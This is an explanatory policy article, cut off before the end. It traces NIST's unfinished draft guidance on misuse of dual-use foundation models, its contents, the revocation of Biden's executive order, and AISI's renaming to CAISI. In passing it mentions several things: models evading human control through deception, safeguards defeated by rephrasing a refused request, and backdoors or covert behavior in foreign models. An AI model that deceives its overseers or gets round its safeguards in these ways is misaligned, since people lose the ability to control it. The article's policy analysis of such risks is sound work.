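# What happened to NIST's draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models after 2025

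## What the two drafts said and what status they had

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which is guidance on how AI developers can keep people from using powerful models to cause serious harm. The first draft came out on 26 July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025. Five days after the second draft, President Trump revoked the executive order that prompted the work. As far as the public record goes, NIST has neither finished the document nor withdrawn it.

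NIST runs research laboratories and publishes technical guidance for industry. Its AI guidance is voluntary and has force only when buyers, auditors or lawmakers choose to measure companies against it.

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI), an office inside NIST, wrote the drafts. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched it in November 2023 while attending the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its job was to facilitate standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments for researchers (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023). NIST (2023) also planned a consortium of outside organizations, and joint work with other agencies and partner countries on how to evaluate models. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

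President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish guidelines to help developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, red-team their systems, which means deliberately attacking them to find flaws. The guidelines had to cover how to assess and manage the safety, security and trustworthiness of these models.

NIST partly met the deadline on its last day, 26 July 2024. According to *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024), it released final versions of a risk profile for generative AI, a guide to secure software development and a plan for engagement on global AI standards, but only a draft of the AISI guidance on misuse. Conrad Stosz, AISI's policy director, told an industry webinar that there was "a lot of room for improvements" and that a final version would come later in 2024 (MeriTalk,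 2024). Comments closed on 9 September, but no final version came that year, and in January 2025 AISI released the second draft for another round of comment. The second draft cites the executive order, the National AI Initiative Act and a newer mandate, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security dated 24 October 2024, which directed AISI itself to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models.

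### The terms

NIST took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the executive order. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data, without needing human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, and works across a wide range of contexts. It also performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards, because the definition depends on what the model can do once someone has got around them.

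Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm. The second draft tied the term to NIST's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its size. The guidance excludes accidents and harm from smaller, specialized models, however serious. The first draft also left bias, discrimination and hallucination to other guidance. The guidance does cover harms that are already happening, such as sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent.

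Marginal risk is the misuse risk that a model adds. To estimate it, a developer compares what a given attacker could do with the model to what that attacker could already do with search engines, existing software and other available models. The estimate depends on the attacker, since a professional laboratory that can already synthesize a known pathogen gains little from a chatbot's advice, while a lone amateur might gain a good deal. It also depends on the date, because a new model adds less risk once a comparable one is widely available, even if the total danger has grown in the meantime.

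### The seven objectives

Both drafts have the same skeleton. AISI set seven objectives and offered practices for reaching each one. Under every practice come recommendations on how to carry it out and a list of documents that could show that the developer had done so. AISI reworded all seven objectives between the drafts:

| First draft (July 2024) | Second draft (January 2025) |
|---|---|
| Anticipate potential misuse risk | Identify potential misuse risk |
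| Establish plans for managing misuse risk | Plan to manage misuse risk |
| Manage the risks of model theft | Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) |
| Measure misuse risk | Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments |
| Ensure that misuse risk is managed before deploying foundation models | Mitigate misuse risk before deployments |
| Collect and respond to information about misuse after deployment | Monitor and respond to misuse |
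| Provide appropriate transparency about misuse risk | Disclose misuse risk management practices |

The work starts before training, when a developer draws up threat profiles under what the second draft calls "Identify potential misuse risk". Each profile describes who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, how much the model would help with each task, and the resulting harm. One capability can require several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a government would use automated vulnerability discovery in different ways.

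Under "Plan to manage misuse risk," the developer then matches each capability it expects to the mitigations it would need. The developer writes down why it considers them adequate and what it will do if later measurements suggest they are not. A company that follows this practice commits to a plan in writing before it has a finished model to sell.

The third objective, "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)", mostly concerns the model's weights, its learned parameters. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's controls. AISI suggested limiting which employees can access the weights and requiring two people to act together. One of its firmest recommendations was that a developer that relies on secrecy to manage misuse should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of a break-in, and should adjust or halt development if it learns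 that the risk has increased.

One practice under "Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments" is to red-team the safeguards. Testers with skills and resources as close as possible to a real attacker's try to get the model to help with a goal set in advance.

Under "Mitigate misuse risk before deployments," the developer uses its measurements to estimate the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, and considers changing or delaying the release if it cannot manage that risk adequately. AISI advised leaving a margin of safety because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release, and making that margin wider where the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain.

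The objective "Monitor and respond to misuse" covers the period after release. One of its five practices is a safe harbor for outside researchers, in which the developer publicly promises not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The last objective, "Disclose misuse risk management practices", includes regular transparency reports on evaluation methods, results and safeguards, in as much detail as the developer can give without creating new risks.

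AISI said that these practices could not guarantee against misuse, and it devoted a section to the weaknesses of the science. It noted that safeguards are often brittle, and that a model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply once an adversary rephrases it. Developers may also lack the experts they need, because much knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is closely guarded.

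### What the second draft added

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The announcement lists five main updates: an appendix on evaluation practices, guidance specific to chemical, biological and cyber misuse, more emphasis on marginal risk, a better fit for open models, and advice for companies and institutions other than the developer.

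The guidance on particular kinds of misuse takes up the most space. The chemical and biological appendix alone is sixteen pages long, compared with twenty-one for the numbered main text, and is more detailed than anything in the first draft. It divides the obstacles facing an attacker into technical, operational and motivational ones. For example, a model may help a novice troubleshoot a laboratory procedure but cannot provide a laboratory. The appendix also groups capabilities by how much legitimate use they have and suggests controls for each group. Literature review and experiment planning are "Mixed Dual-Use", for which a basic identity check and monitoring may be enough. Step-by-step laboratory help is "High-Impact Dual-Use", for which the developer might also verify that the user belongs to a recognized institution. Help with spreading an agent is "Predominantly Harmful" and may call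 for highly restricted access.

This method depends partly on federal agencies. NIST expected them to give developers suitable threat profiles because they hold sensitive information about attackers and past incidents that companies do not have. A developer working alone could still test its model and set access tiers, but it would have to guess more about the threat.

The cyber appendix describes three ways a model can increase the scale of attacks. It can let attackers mount more attacks with the same resources by automating slow work, such as tailoring malware to each target. It can raise their success rate by giving them access to better techniques. It can also make a kind of attack possible for people who could not have carried it out before. AISI advised developers to look for the steps that currently limit a group of attackers and to ask whether the model removes them.

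The third new appendix lists ways to test for misuse risk, from written questions to supervised laboratory work. AISI meant it to make the general advice on measurement easier to apply.

The first draft already included the idea of marginal risk in one recommendation on assessing impact, which told developers to compare the model with the alternatives open to an attacker. The second draft extends the idea to the whole document, which now applies only to the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. This matters most to developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to download. They can argue that their model adds little to what is already available, and the second draft makes that argument relevant to the guidance.

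Other changes also serve open developers. "Model theft" became "unauthorized access", and AISI added the words "if necessary" to the objective, which makes sense for a company that plans to release its weights. Among its example mitigations, AISI suggested that a developer first offer a model through an online service and watch its effects before publishing the weights, since publication can hardly be reversed. For models already published, it proposed that developers set up a channel for learning about misuse and cooperate with hosting platforms against versions distributed to increase misuse.

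The second draft adds a section of advice for eight other groups in the supply chain. Cloud companies can protect the weights they store. Hosting platforms and app stores can write terms of service against misuse and report evidence of it. Businesses that adapt a model for their own product can start from the developer's risk information and assess what their own use adds. Auditors, academic researchers, government agencies and the public each get a paragraph. The first draft named most of these groups in its scope section, but it suggested little for them beyond sharing information and building suitable mitigations into their own systems.

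### What the drafts left to the developer

Neither draft specifies a level of risk that NIST considers too high. Both leave that choice to the company, but the first draft put more pressure on the company to make it openly. One of its practices was to identify the level of misuse risk that the organization considers unacceptable. The developer would set a threshold for each threat profile, taking the model's benefits into account, and record it. Under another practice, the developer would compare predicted risk with its tolerance before developing a more capable model, and halt or adjust development until the risk of theft was within its thresholds.

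The second draft drops both practices and has 20 in total, where the first had 21. It replaces the threshold with matching capabilities to mitigations, and recommends considering risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances". Tolerances come up in one other place, where the draft says that a company's records of a decision to deploy should show that the risks were within its own tolerances. There is no longer a separate step for the company to state what those are. Someone checking a company against the second draft could see whether it had drawn up threat profiles, tested its safeguards and recorded its reasoning, but would find it harder to show that the company had accepted more risk than it had said it would.

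Several smaller edits point the same way:

- On releases that the developer cannot make safe enough, the options in the first draft were to modify, delay or cancel. The second draft mentions modifying or delaying.
- Where no safeguard suffices, the first draft allowed that it may be right not to develop the model at all. The corresponding line in the second draft stops at delaying development.
- The first draft recommended red teams of outside experts with meaningful independence from the developer. In the second, independence is one factor among several in choosing a team.
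- In the first draft, the people who receive a company's risk information should be independent of the development process and able to disclose failings publicly. The second draft has the company share such information "as appropriate", to advance the science of AI safety.

The edits loosened some parts of the guidance and expanded others. The second draft extended misuse reporting from employees to the public, and it has developers report on evaluations after release as well as before. NIST's announcement doesn't mention that the threshold practice was dropped or explain why. One argument for dropping it is that AISI considered the methods for measuring misuse risk immature, and a numerical limit is of little use if nobody can reliably tell whether a model exceeds it. But the first draft acknowledged this immaturity just as openly and still asked for thresholds.

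The developer decides which practices suit its case and may replace any of them with its own methods. AISI suggested that a developer doing so keep similar records and explain why the substitute works at least as well. The second draft adds that organizations should meet the objectives in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate". The developer also judges what counts as adequate mitigation, how wide the margin of safety should be, and how much to publish, and no one inspects its records.

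### From public draft to final version

NIST (2020) sets out the agency's procedure for documents of this kind. A draft posted for public comment is by definition not final. After the comments come in, NIST may revise the text and publish a final version, which it can later correct through an errata update or replace with a new revision. Each version gets a permanent digital address and normally stays online there after a newer one appears. The procedure has no deadline for finalizing a draft and no rule by which an unfinished draft lapses.

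The labels on the two drafts, "ipd" and "2pd", stand for initial public draft and second public draft. NIST's *Publication Identifier Syntax* (2022) defines them, along with categories for work-in-progress drafts, preliminary drafts and final publications. A second public draft does not guarantee that the next version will be final. AI 800-1 would have been voluntary even in final form, so its draft status does not change what a company must do. But an auditor could cite a final version as NIST's settled advice, whereas anyone citing the draft has to allow that NIST was still asking whether the advice was right. AISI also warned in the second draft's chemical and biological appendix and its cyber appendix that cross-references might not match the main text.

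NIST's procedure for withdrawing a publication is to add a cover page at the front that gives the reason and names any replacement. Neither draft of AI 800-1 has one. Both drafts were also on NIST's list of current drafts dated 2 March 2026, more than a year after the second came out. The listing is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the text, because the list also includes drafts from as far back as 2019 and still shows the first draft of AI 800-1 next to the version that replaced it.

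## How the revocation of Executive Order 14110 left the draft unfinished

AISI gave the public two months, until 15 March 2025, to comment on the second draft. Five days into that period, President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance. Later that week he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the order. NIST still kept the comment period open until the deadline.

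### Why AI 800-1 was still a draft in January 2025

NIST released the first draft of AI 800-1 on 26 July 2024. On the same day, it finished three other documents that it had released as drafts on 29 April, less than three months earlier. At the same pace, AISI would have finished AI 800-1 by late October, before the presidential election.

AISI took longer, spending 128 days on a revision after the first comment period closed in September 2024 and then asking for comments on the result. A second round made sense for a text that had changed so much, but it meant that the comments would arrive nearly eight weeks after the inauguration and that the new administration would have to approve any final version. The revocation may explain why the work stopped, but the draft was still unfinished at that point because AISI had started late and chosen a second round.

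### The comment period under a new president

NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025) ran in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Its full title cites the paragraphs of Biden's Executive Order 14110 that the draft was meant to answer. The notice listed the order and 15 U.S.C. 272, the statute that sets out NIST's general functions, as its legal authorities. NIST promised to post all relevant comments in an online docket, NIST-2025-0001, and on its web page about the order.

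Trump revoked the order on 20 January. It was the 59th of 78 Biden-era actions that he cancelled together in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). His stated reasons concerned diversity programs, the border, and climate policy and regulation, and none was specific to AI. He also told the directors of the White House's domestic policy and economic councils to review all federal actions taken under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

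Three days after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". He told his advisers on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review every policy, regulation or other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or stood in its way. The heads of the agencies concerned would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.

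AI 800-1 fell within this review because NIST had published it in response to the revoked order. Trump did not mention the draft, though he named two memoranda from the White House budget office and gave that office 60 days to revise them. The review of everything else was to begin immediately, but he set no deadline for finishing it and did not require his advisers to publish their findings. There is no public sign that they reached a decision about the draft.

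Officials could have argued that the draft fit Trump's AI policy or that it conflicted with it. Trump defined the purpose of AI dominance as promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Guidance against chemical, biological and cyber attacks serves national security, and NIST had presented the second draft as part of an effort to "advance American leadership in artificial intelligence innovation". But AISI also advised companies to consider delaying a release if they could not manage its risks, and an official mainly concerned with competitiveness could see that as an obstacle, even though the guidance was voluntary.

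NIST kept the comment period open during the review. It updated its announcement of the draft on 4 February, two weeks after the revocation, and left the invitation to comment in place. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a policy research group, submitted comments on 14 March, the day before the deadline. It drew them from four of its own reports, two of them prepared with a 20-person working group from leading AI laboratories, industry, universities and civil society. Because the comments mostly reused existing work, they are only modest evidence that the institute had confidence in the process.

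### What the revocation removed and what it left

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. When a president revokes one, agencies no longer have to carry it out, but they keep any powers that Congress has given them separately. NIST had cited four legal bases for its work, two in the notice and three in the draft, with Executive Order 14110 in both:

| Basis | What it gave NIST | What happened to it |
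|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.1(a)(ii) | An instruction to establish guidelines within 270 days | Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, section 3.3(e)(ii) | An instruction to AISI to issue guidance within 180 days | Trump rescinded the memorandum on 5 June 2026 |
| National AI Initiative Act, 15 U.S.C. 278h-1 | A general duty to advance AI guidelines, and power to support voluntary standards | Neither January order changed it |
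| NIST's general statute, 15 U.S.C. 272 | Power to advise industry on technical problems and help it develop measurements | Neither January order changed it |

The two statutes give NIST enough authority for a document like AI 800-1. Under the AI provision in the U.S. Code, NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for artificial intelligence, and its director "may" support the development of best practices and voluntary standards for trustworthy systems, including their safety and resistance to adversarial attacks. The general statute, *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) in the U.S. Code, is broader. It allows the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to carry out NIST's purposes.

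Trump left these powers alone. Both January orders state that nothing in them impairs the authority that the law grants to an agency. NIST could therefore have published a final AI 800-1 at any time after the revocation without new permission from Congress or a new executive order. It has kept using these powers since then. It published NIST AI 800-4, a later number in the same series, and in July 2026 it released an initial public draft on another subject, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. So AI 800-1 did not stall because NIST had lost its general authority to write AI guidance.

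But the statutes do not require NIST to finish AI 800-1. Congress asked for guidelines on trustworthy AI, a voluntary risk management framework and ways to test for bias, and did not mention the misuse of powerful models. Congress also authorized specific sums for this AI work only through fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, though lawmakers can still fund the work without an authorization.

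An overloaded agency usually does the work it has been ordered to do before the work it is merely allowed to do. Finishing AI 800-1 also carried a new risk after 20 January, because if the president's advisers judged the final version an obstacle to AI dominance after NIST published it, the head of the agency would have to consider rescinding it.

The revocation also cut a link between the guidance and a planned reporting requirement. Biden had directed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report on their work to the government. According to his order (Federal Register, 2023), the reports were to include each model's results in red-team tests based on the guidance NIST would develop under section 4.1(a)(ii), which AI 800-1 was meant to fulfill.

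Until NIST had that guidance, companies were to report any red-team tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Pending a more precise definition from the Commerce Department, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

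Under this plan, a company could have ignored AI 800-1's advice, but it would have had to tell the government how its model performed on tests that followed NIST's guidance. Trump's revocation of the order removed this means of influencing companies. NIST could still have finished the text on its own authority, but it could not have restored the reporting duty by itself.

Biden had used emergency powers for another part of the order, which concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. Because of this, Trump formally reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House on 17 March, two days after the comment period closed, in a letter citing the emergency-powers laws (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The guidance had never depended on those laws.

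### The instruction that outlasted the order

Biden had given AISI a second and more specific instruction three months before he left office. It is in section 3.3(e)(ii) of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as National Security Memorandum 25. Within 180 days of 24 October 2024, AISI was to issue guidance for developers on testing, evaluating and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models. Biden listed the topics it had to include:

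- how to measure capabilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons or automate cyberattacks;
- how to address societal risks, such as the use of models to harass or impersonate people;
- how to develop measures against malicious or improper use;
- how to test whether those measures work;
- how to manage risk at every stage, from before development to release.

The second draft already dealt with much of this, and AISI cited the memorandum in it, so it evidently saw the two as connected.

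The 180 days ended on 22 April 2025, only 38 days after the comment period closed. AISI had needed more than three times as long to turn the first round of comments into a new draft, so it would have had trouble finishing the final text on time even if the election had gone the other way.

Biden probably wanted final guidance by 22 April, and that date passed without it. His order told AISI only to "issue guidance" and did not specify a final version, so the January draft arguably met the deadline. But he also ordered federal agencies to follow the resulting chemical and biological advice when they built models trained substantially on such data and released them to the public. Agencies could hardly do that while NIST was still asking people to correct the text.

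Trump did not include National Security Memorandum 25 among the 78 actions he revoked on his first day. He instead told his National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by 6 March which ones to rescind. That January, in *The National Security Memo on AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) thought it unclear how much the memorandum would matter after the election, since Trump could rescind it on his first day. Trump left it in place for more than sixteen months.

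During that time AISI, and later its successor, had an overdue presidential instruction to issue the guidance, but the instruction was weak. Biden's memorandum told AISI to build on guidelines issued under Executive Order 14110, which had been revoked. It also set no penalty for missing the deadline, and the official who could have pressed AISI to meet it now worked for a president who was reviewing whether to keep the memorandum.

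Trump ended the instruction on 5 June 2026, when he rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum is mainly about getting advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies and making sure that no supplier can switch it off. Biden had addressed his memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce, among others, and given AISI a series of tasks, but Trump left the Secretary off his list of addressees and gave no task to NIST or the Center. He did ask intelligence and defense leaders for testing methods and baseline security practices, but these are for the government's own national security systems and will not give companies advice on misuse of the models they sell.

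Trump did not define "associated guidance," so it is unclear whether he also rescinded AI 800-1. The phrase probably does not cover the draft. AISI published the first draft three months before Biden signed the memorandum, and NIST's Federal Register notice for the second draft does not cite the memorandum. The phrase fits better with documents written to carry out the memorandum, such as the framework for AI governance in national security that, as RAND describes, the Biden White House released alongside it. The argument for including the draft is that AISI named the memorandum as one of its mandates. Even then, readers would not know that the draft had been rescinded unless NIST withdrew it.

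Earlier that week, Trump had issued Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury, NIST and several security agencies until 1 August 2026 to develop a voluntary framework for AI companies to disclose their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110. But a disclosure framework is narrower than AI 800-1, which advises developers on managing misuse from planning to release, and it does not by itself revive that draft.

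### The draft's status since the comments closed

Searches have found no final version of AI 800-1, withdrawal notice or archive notice. The last formal step that outside observers have recorded is the close of comments on 15 March 2025. In December 2025, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation around the world, still listed this as the latest event.

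NIST's website does not reliably show whether anyone is working on the text. On 14 March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page still invited comments by 15 March 2025. It also still listed the responsible office as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a name the government had dropped in June 2025. NIST had last updated the page on 17 January 2025, three days before the revocation. The invitation probably remains because nobody has maintained the page, and it does not show that NIST would still consider a late comment.

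In June 2026, NIST's list of AI news still included the announcement of the second draft, and in August its news list still included the 2024 announcement of the first. Government websites normally keep old press releases, so these listings are weak evidence about the state of the project, but they do show that NIST had not removed the drafts from the public record of its work.

The accurate label for the document is therefore "second public draft, January 2025, comments closed". Trump rescinded the presidential instructions behind the draft, but the draft itself was not rescinded. It is also not current NIST guidance, because NIST has never approved it. NIST may have decided internally to abandon the text, or it may have just stopped working on it. Its publication rules set no deadline, so the public record would look the same in either case.

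## How the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, eighty days after comments closed on the second draft, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office stayed inside NIST and kept most of its work on dangerous uses of AI. Lutnick did not mention AI 800-1.

### Lutnick's statement

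The official reason for the change, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, was that AI could greatly strengthen the economy and national security. The department said it would use its scientific and industrial expertise to understand what the new systems can do and to find vulnerabilities and threats in systems built in the US and abroad.

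AISI could have done all of that under its old name. Lutnick's remarks come closer to explaining why he wanted a change. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be limited "by these standards". He promised CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems "secure to our national security standards".

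Lutnick did not identify the standards he objected to, and AISI had no power to regulate. He may have meant the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked, or Biden's AI policy in general. An official deciding what to do with AI 800-1 could have taken his first remark as a warning against publishing it and his last as a reason to finish it.

### The old mission and the new one

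Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks and made it industry's main contact in the government. Most of AISI's comparable tasks came from National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden White House issued in 2024.

| Area | AISI | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | Primary government contact for AI developers on voluntary testing | The same, plus collaborative research |
| Guidance | How developers should test for and manage risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | Guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
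| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, system autonomy, and risks to rights where appropriate | "Demonstrable" risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones, under voluntary agreements |
| AI competition | No comparable task | Compare US and adversary systems, and track the use of foreign AI and the state of competition |
| Flaws in adversaries' systems | No comparable task | Look for backdoors, other covert behavior and malign foreign influence |
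| Other agencies | Coordinate testing and receive their results | Develop evaluation methods and run evaluations with them |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with partner countries on evaluation | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international standards |
| AI-generated content | Support standards for authenticating it | No task |

CAISI inherited the role of industry's contact for arranging voluntary tests, which Biden had given AISI seven months earlier. Lutnick's three examples of demonstrable risks are the first three of the four on Biden's list, in the same order.

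The fourth was system autonomy, which covers what a model might do without a person directing it. Lutnick left it out, along with the risks to privacy, civil rights and freedom of expression that Biden wanted voluntary tests to address where appropriate. He also gave CAISI no work on marking synthetic content. In March 2024, AISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had described that work as a focus of the institute, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

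The AISI strategy that the U.S. Department of Commerce published in May 2024 started from the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The second principle would still suit CAISI, but none of Lutnick's six tasks includes the word "safety".

Some of these omissions had less formal effect than they seem to. Lutnick introduced his three dangers with "such as", so CAISI could test for others. Biden's memorandum also stayed in force for another year, and a Commerce Secretary's press statement could not cancel it, so the office was still officially required to look for autonomous malicious behavior and report its findings to the president annually.

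The tasks concerning foreign systems are new, and the international work has a different purpose. Lutnick asked CAISI to guard against other countries' rules, which was not a formal task of AISI. Commercial interests were not new to the office, though, since AISI had talked to allied governments about fair conditions for companies operating globally, as Nextgov noted.

Lutnick shortened the list of harms, but he also extended the work to foreign systems and gave the institute a role in trade policy, so he only partly narrowed its mission.

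The cuts also left the subject of AI 800-1, deliberate misuse, mostly intact. The second draft's appendices give separate guidance on each of the three dangers Lutnick kept. The clearest exception is the drafts' coverage of sexual abuse images, which are hard to classify as national security risks.

CAISI's new mission matches the drafts less closely on guidance than on testing. CAISI is supposed to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but its guidelines are supposed to concern the "security of AI systems", which often means protecting the system itself from attack. The Trump White House's June 2026 memorandum on national security later defined AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, a definition that a chatbot could meet while still helping a criminal write malware.

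On this reading, only the drafts' third objective, protecting the model from unauthorized access, clearly belongs to CAISI's work on guidelines. A broader reading would include safeguards against misuse, since attackers have to break them. Lutnick did not define the term, so CAISI could have used the broader reading to justify finishing the text.

The word "demonstrable" may be another difficulty. The drafts call for developers to write threat profiles before training, when nobody can yet demonstrate what the model will do. An official who read the word strictly might have objected to that, but the same official might have liked the second draft's greater emphasis on marginal risk.

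### How people received the change

Some supporters of AI oversight were relieved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson thought it reflected support from both parties, industry groups and the public. He was more concerned about whether Congress would give CAISI enough resources and authority.

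Paulo Carvao, however, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. In a 4 June opinion piece excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised both to uphold national security standards and to stop limiting innovators with them. In a second piece a month later, Carvao (2025) described the new name as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

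Trade reporters were divided in much the same way. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) presented the change as a turn toward national security and deregulation. Despite its headline, MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* understood Lutnick to mean that safety concerns would remain. Nextgov expected CAISI to keep developing guidance as well as testing models, in line with the administration's light-touch approach to regulation.

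Carson's reading has held up better on testing. By May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the office's core function as largely unchanged despite the rhetoric. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their existing AISI agreements to match Trump's priorities, and three more companies had joined. But neither these agreements nor Carson's comments addressed whether the office would finish AISI's guidance, and Carvao's account of changing priorities is more useful on that question.

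### What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI

The administration gave CAISI a longer list of work in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Sixteen separate recommendations name the office, though it leads only some of the work. It would:

- evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks together with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and help keep the tests up to date;
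- assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behavior, compare them with American ones, and study how far Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship;
- help collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects;
- work with leading American developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and help write technical standards for high-security data centers;
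- help other agencies share information about AI security threats, respond to incidents and set an assurance standard for the intelligence community;
- help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year;
- join research on how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them withstand attacks, and help organize a hackathon to test them;
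- recruit leading AI researchers.

The first item asks CAISI to consider more types of weapons than Lutnick had. Lutnick did not list nuclear risk, which Biden had left to the Department of Energy. Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluations, with help from agencies that have the relevant expertise.

The plan does not recommend that NIST or CAISI write guidance for developers on managing misuse, and it does not mention AI 800-1. Trump's advisers wrote in the introduction that the country must keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing its advanced technologies, but the recommendations that follow from this mainly concern testing and securing models.

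Two recommendations come closer to guidance. Under one, the Department of Homeland Security would advise private companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. Under the other, CAISI would help developers protect their innovations, which overlaps with the drafts' advice on stolen model weights. Neither covers how a developer should decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

The White House did ask NIST to change another document, the AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to AI risk published in 2023. It asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The White House also asked NIST to consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detectors into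 a formal guideline.

Under a broader instruction, the White House budget office was to work with all agencies to identify, revise or repeal rules and "guidance documents" that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". This could have included AI 800-1, though whether a voluntary draft met that description would have been a matter of interpretation.

Several policy researchers welcomed the plan's approach to national security. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, singled out the section on evaluating frontier models as promising. In *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the institute's Peter Wildeford was pleased that the administration took AI security and reliability seriously. Both were responding to the plan to test models, and they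 praised it despite the absence of guidance for developers on misuse.

### Why NIST may have left the drafts unfinished

NIST does not appear to have publicly explained why AI 800-1 is unfinished. CAISI's mission covers the main dangers the drafts address, so the mission alone cannot explain this. There are four plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

#### The drafts came from a revoked order

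Republicans had campaigned against Executive Order 14110 before Trump revoked it. The party's 2024 platform, quoted in the newspaper The National, promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous executive order". Trump's Action Plan says the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The later instruction to AISI also came from the order. Biden issued the memorandum containing it to carry out another section of the order, according to the opening lines of *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the copy in AGORA, a Georgetown database of AI policy documents. The law firm Covington read the memorandum as requiring AISI to build on the July 2024 draft (*White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024).

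But other AISI work survived its association with Biden. Lutnick kept the office, its role with industry and most of its testing, in some places describing them in nearly the same words as Biden. The administration's stated reasons for eventually rescinding the memorandum do not fit the drafts well either. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticized the memorandum for burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single suppliers, which has little to do with advising companies on biological or cyber misuse. The drafts' origin explains why nobody was required to finish them, but it is a weaker explanation for why nobody did so voluntarily.

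#### The office lacked the staff

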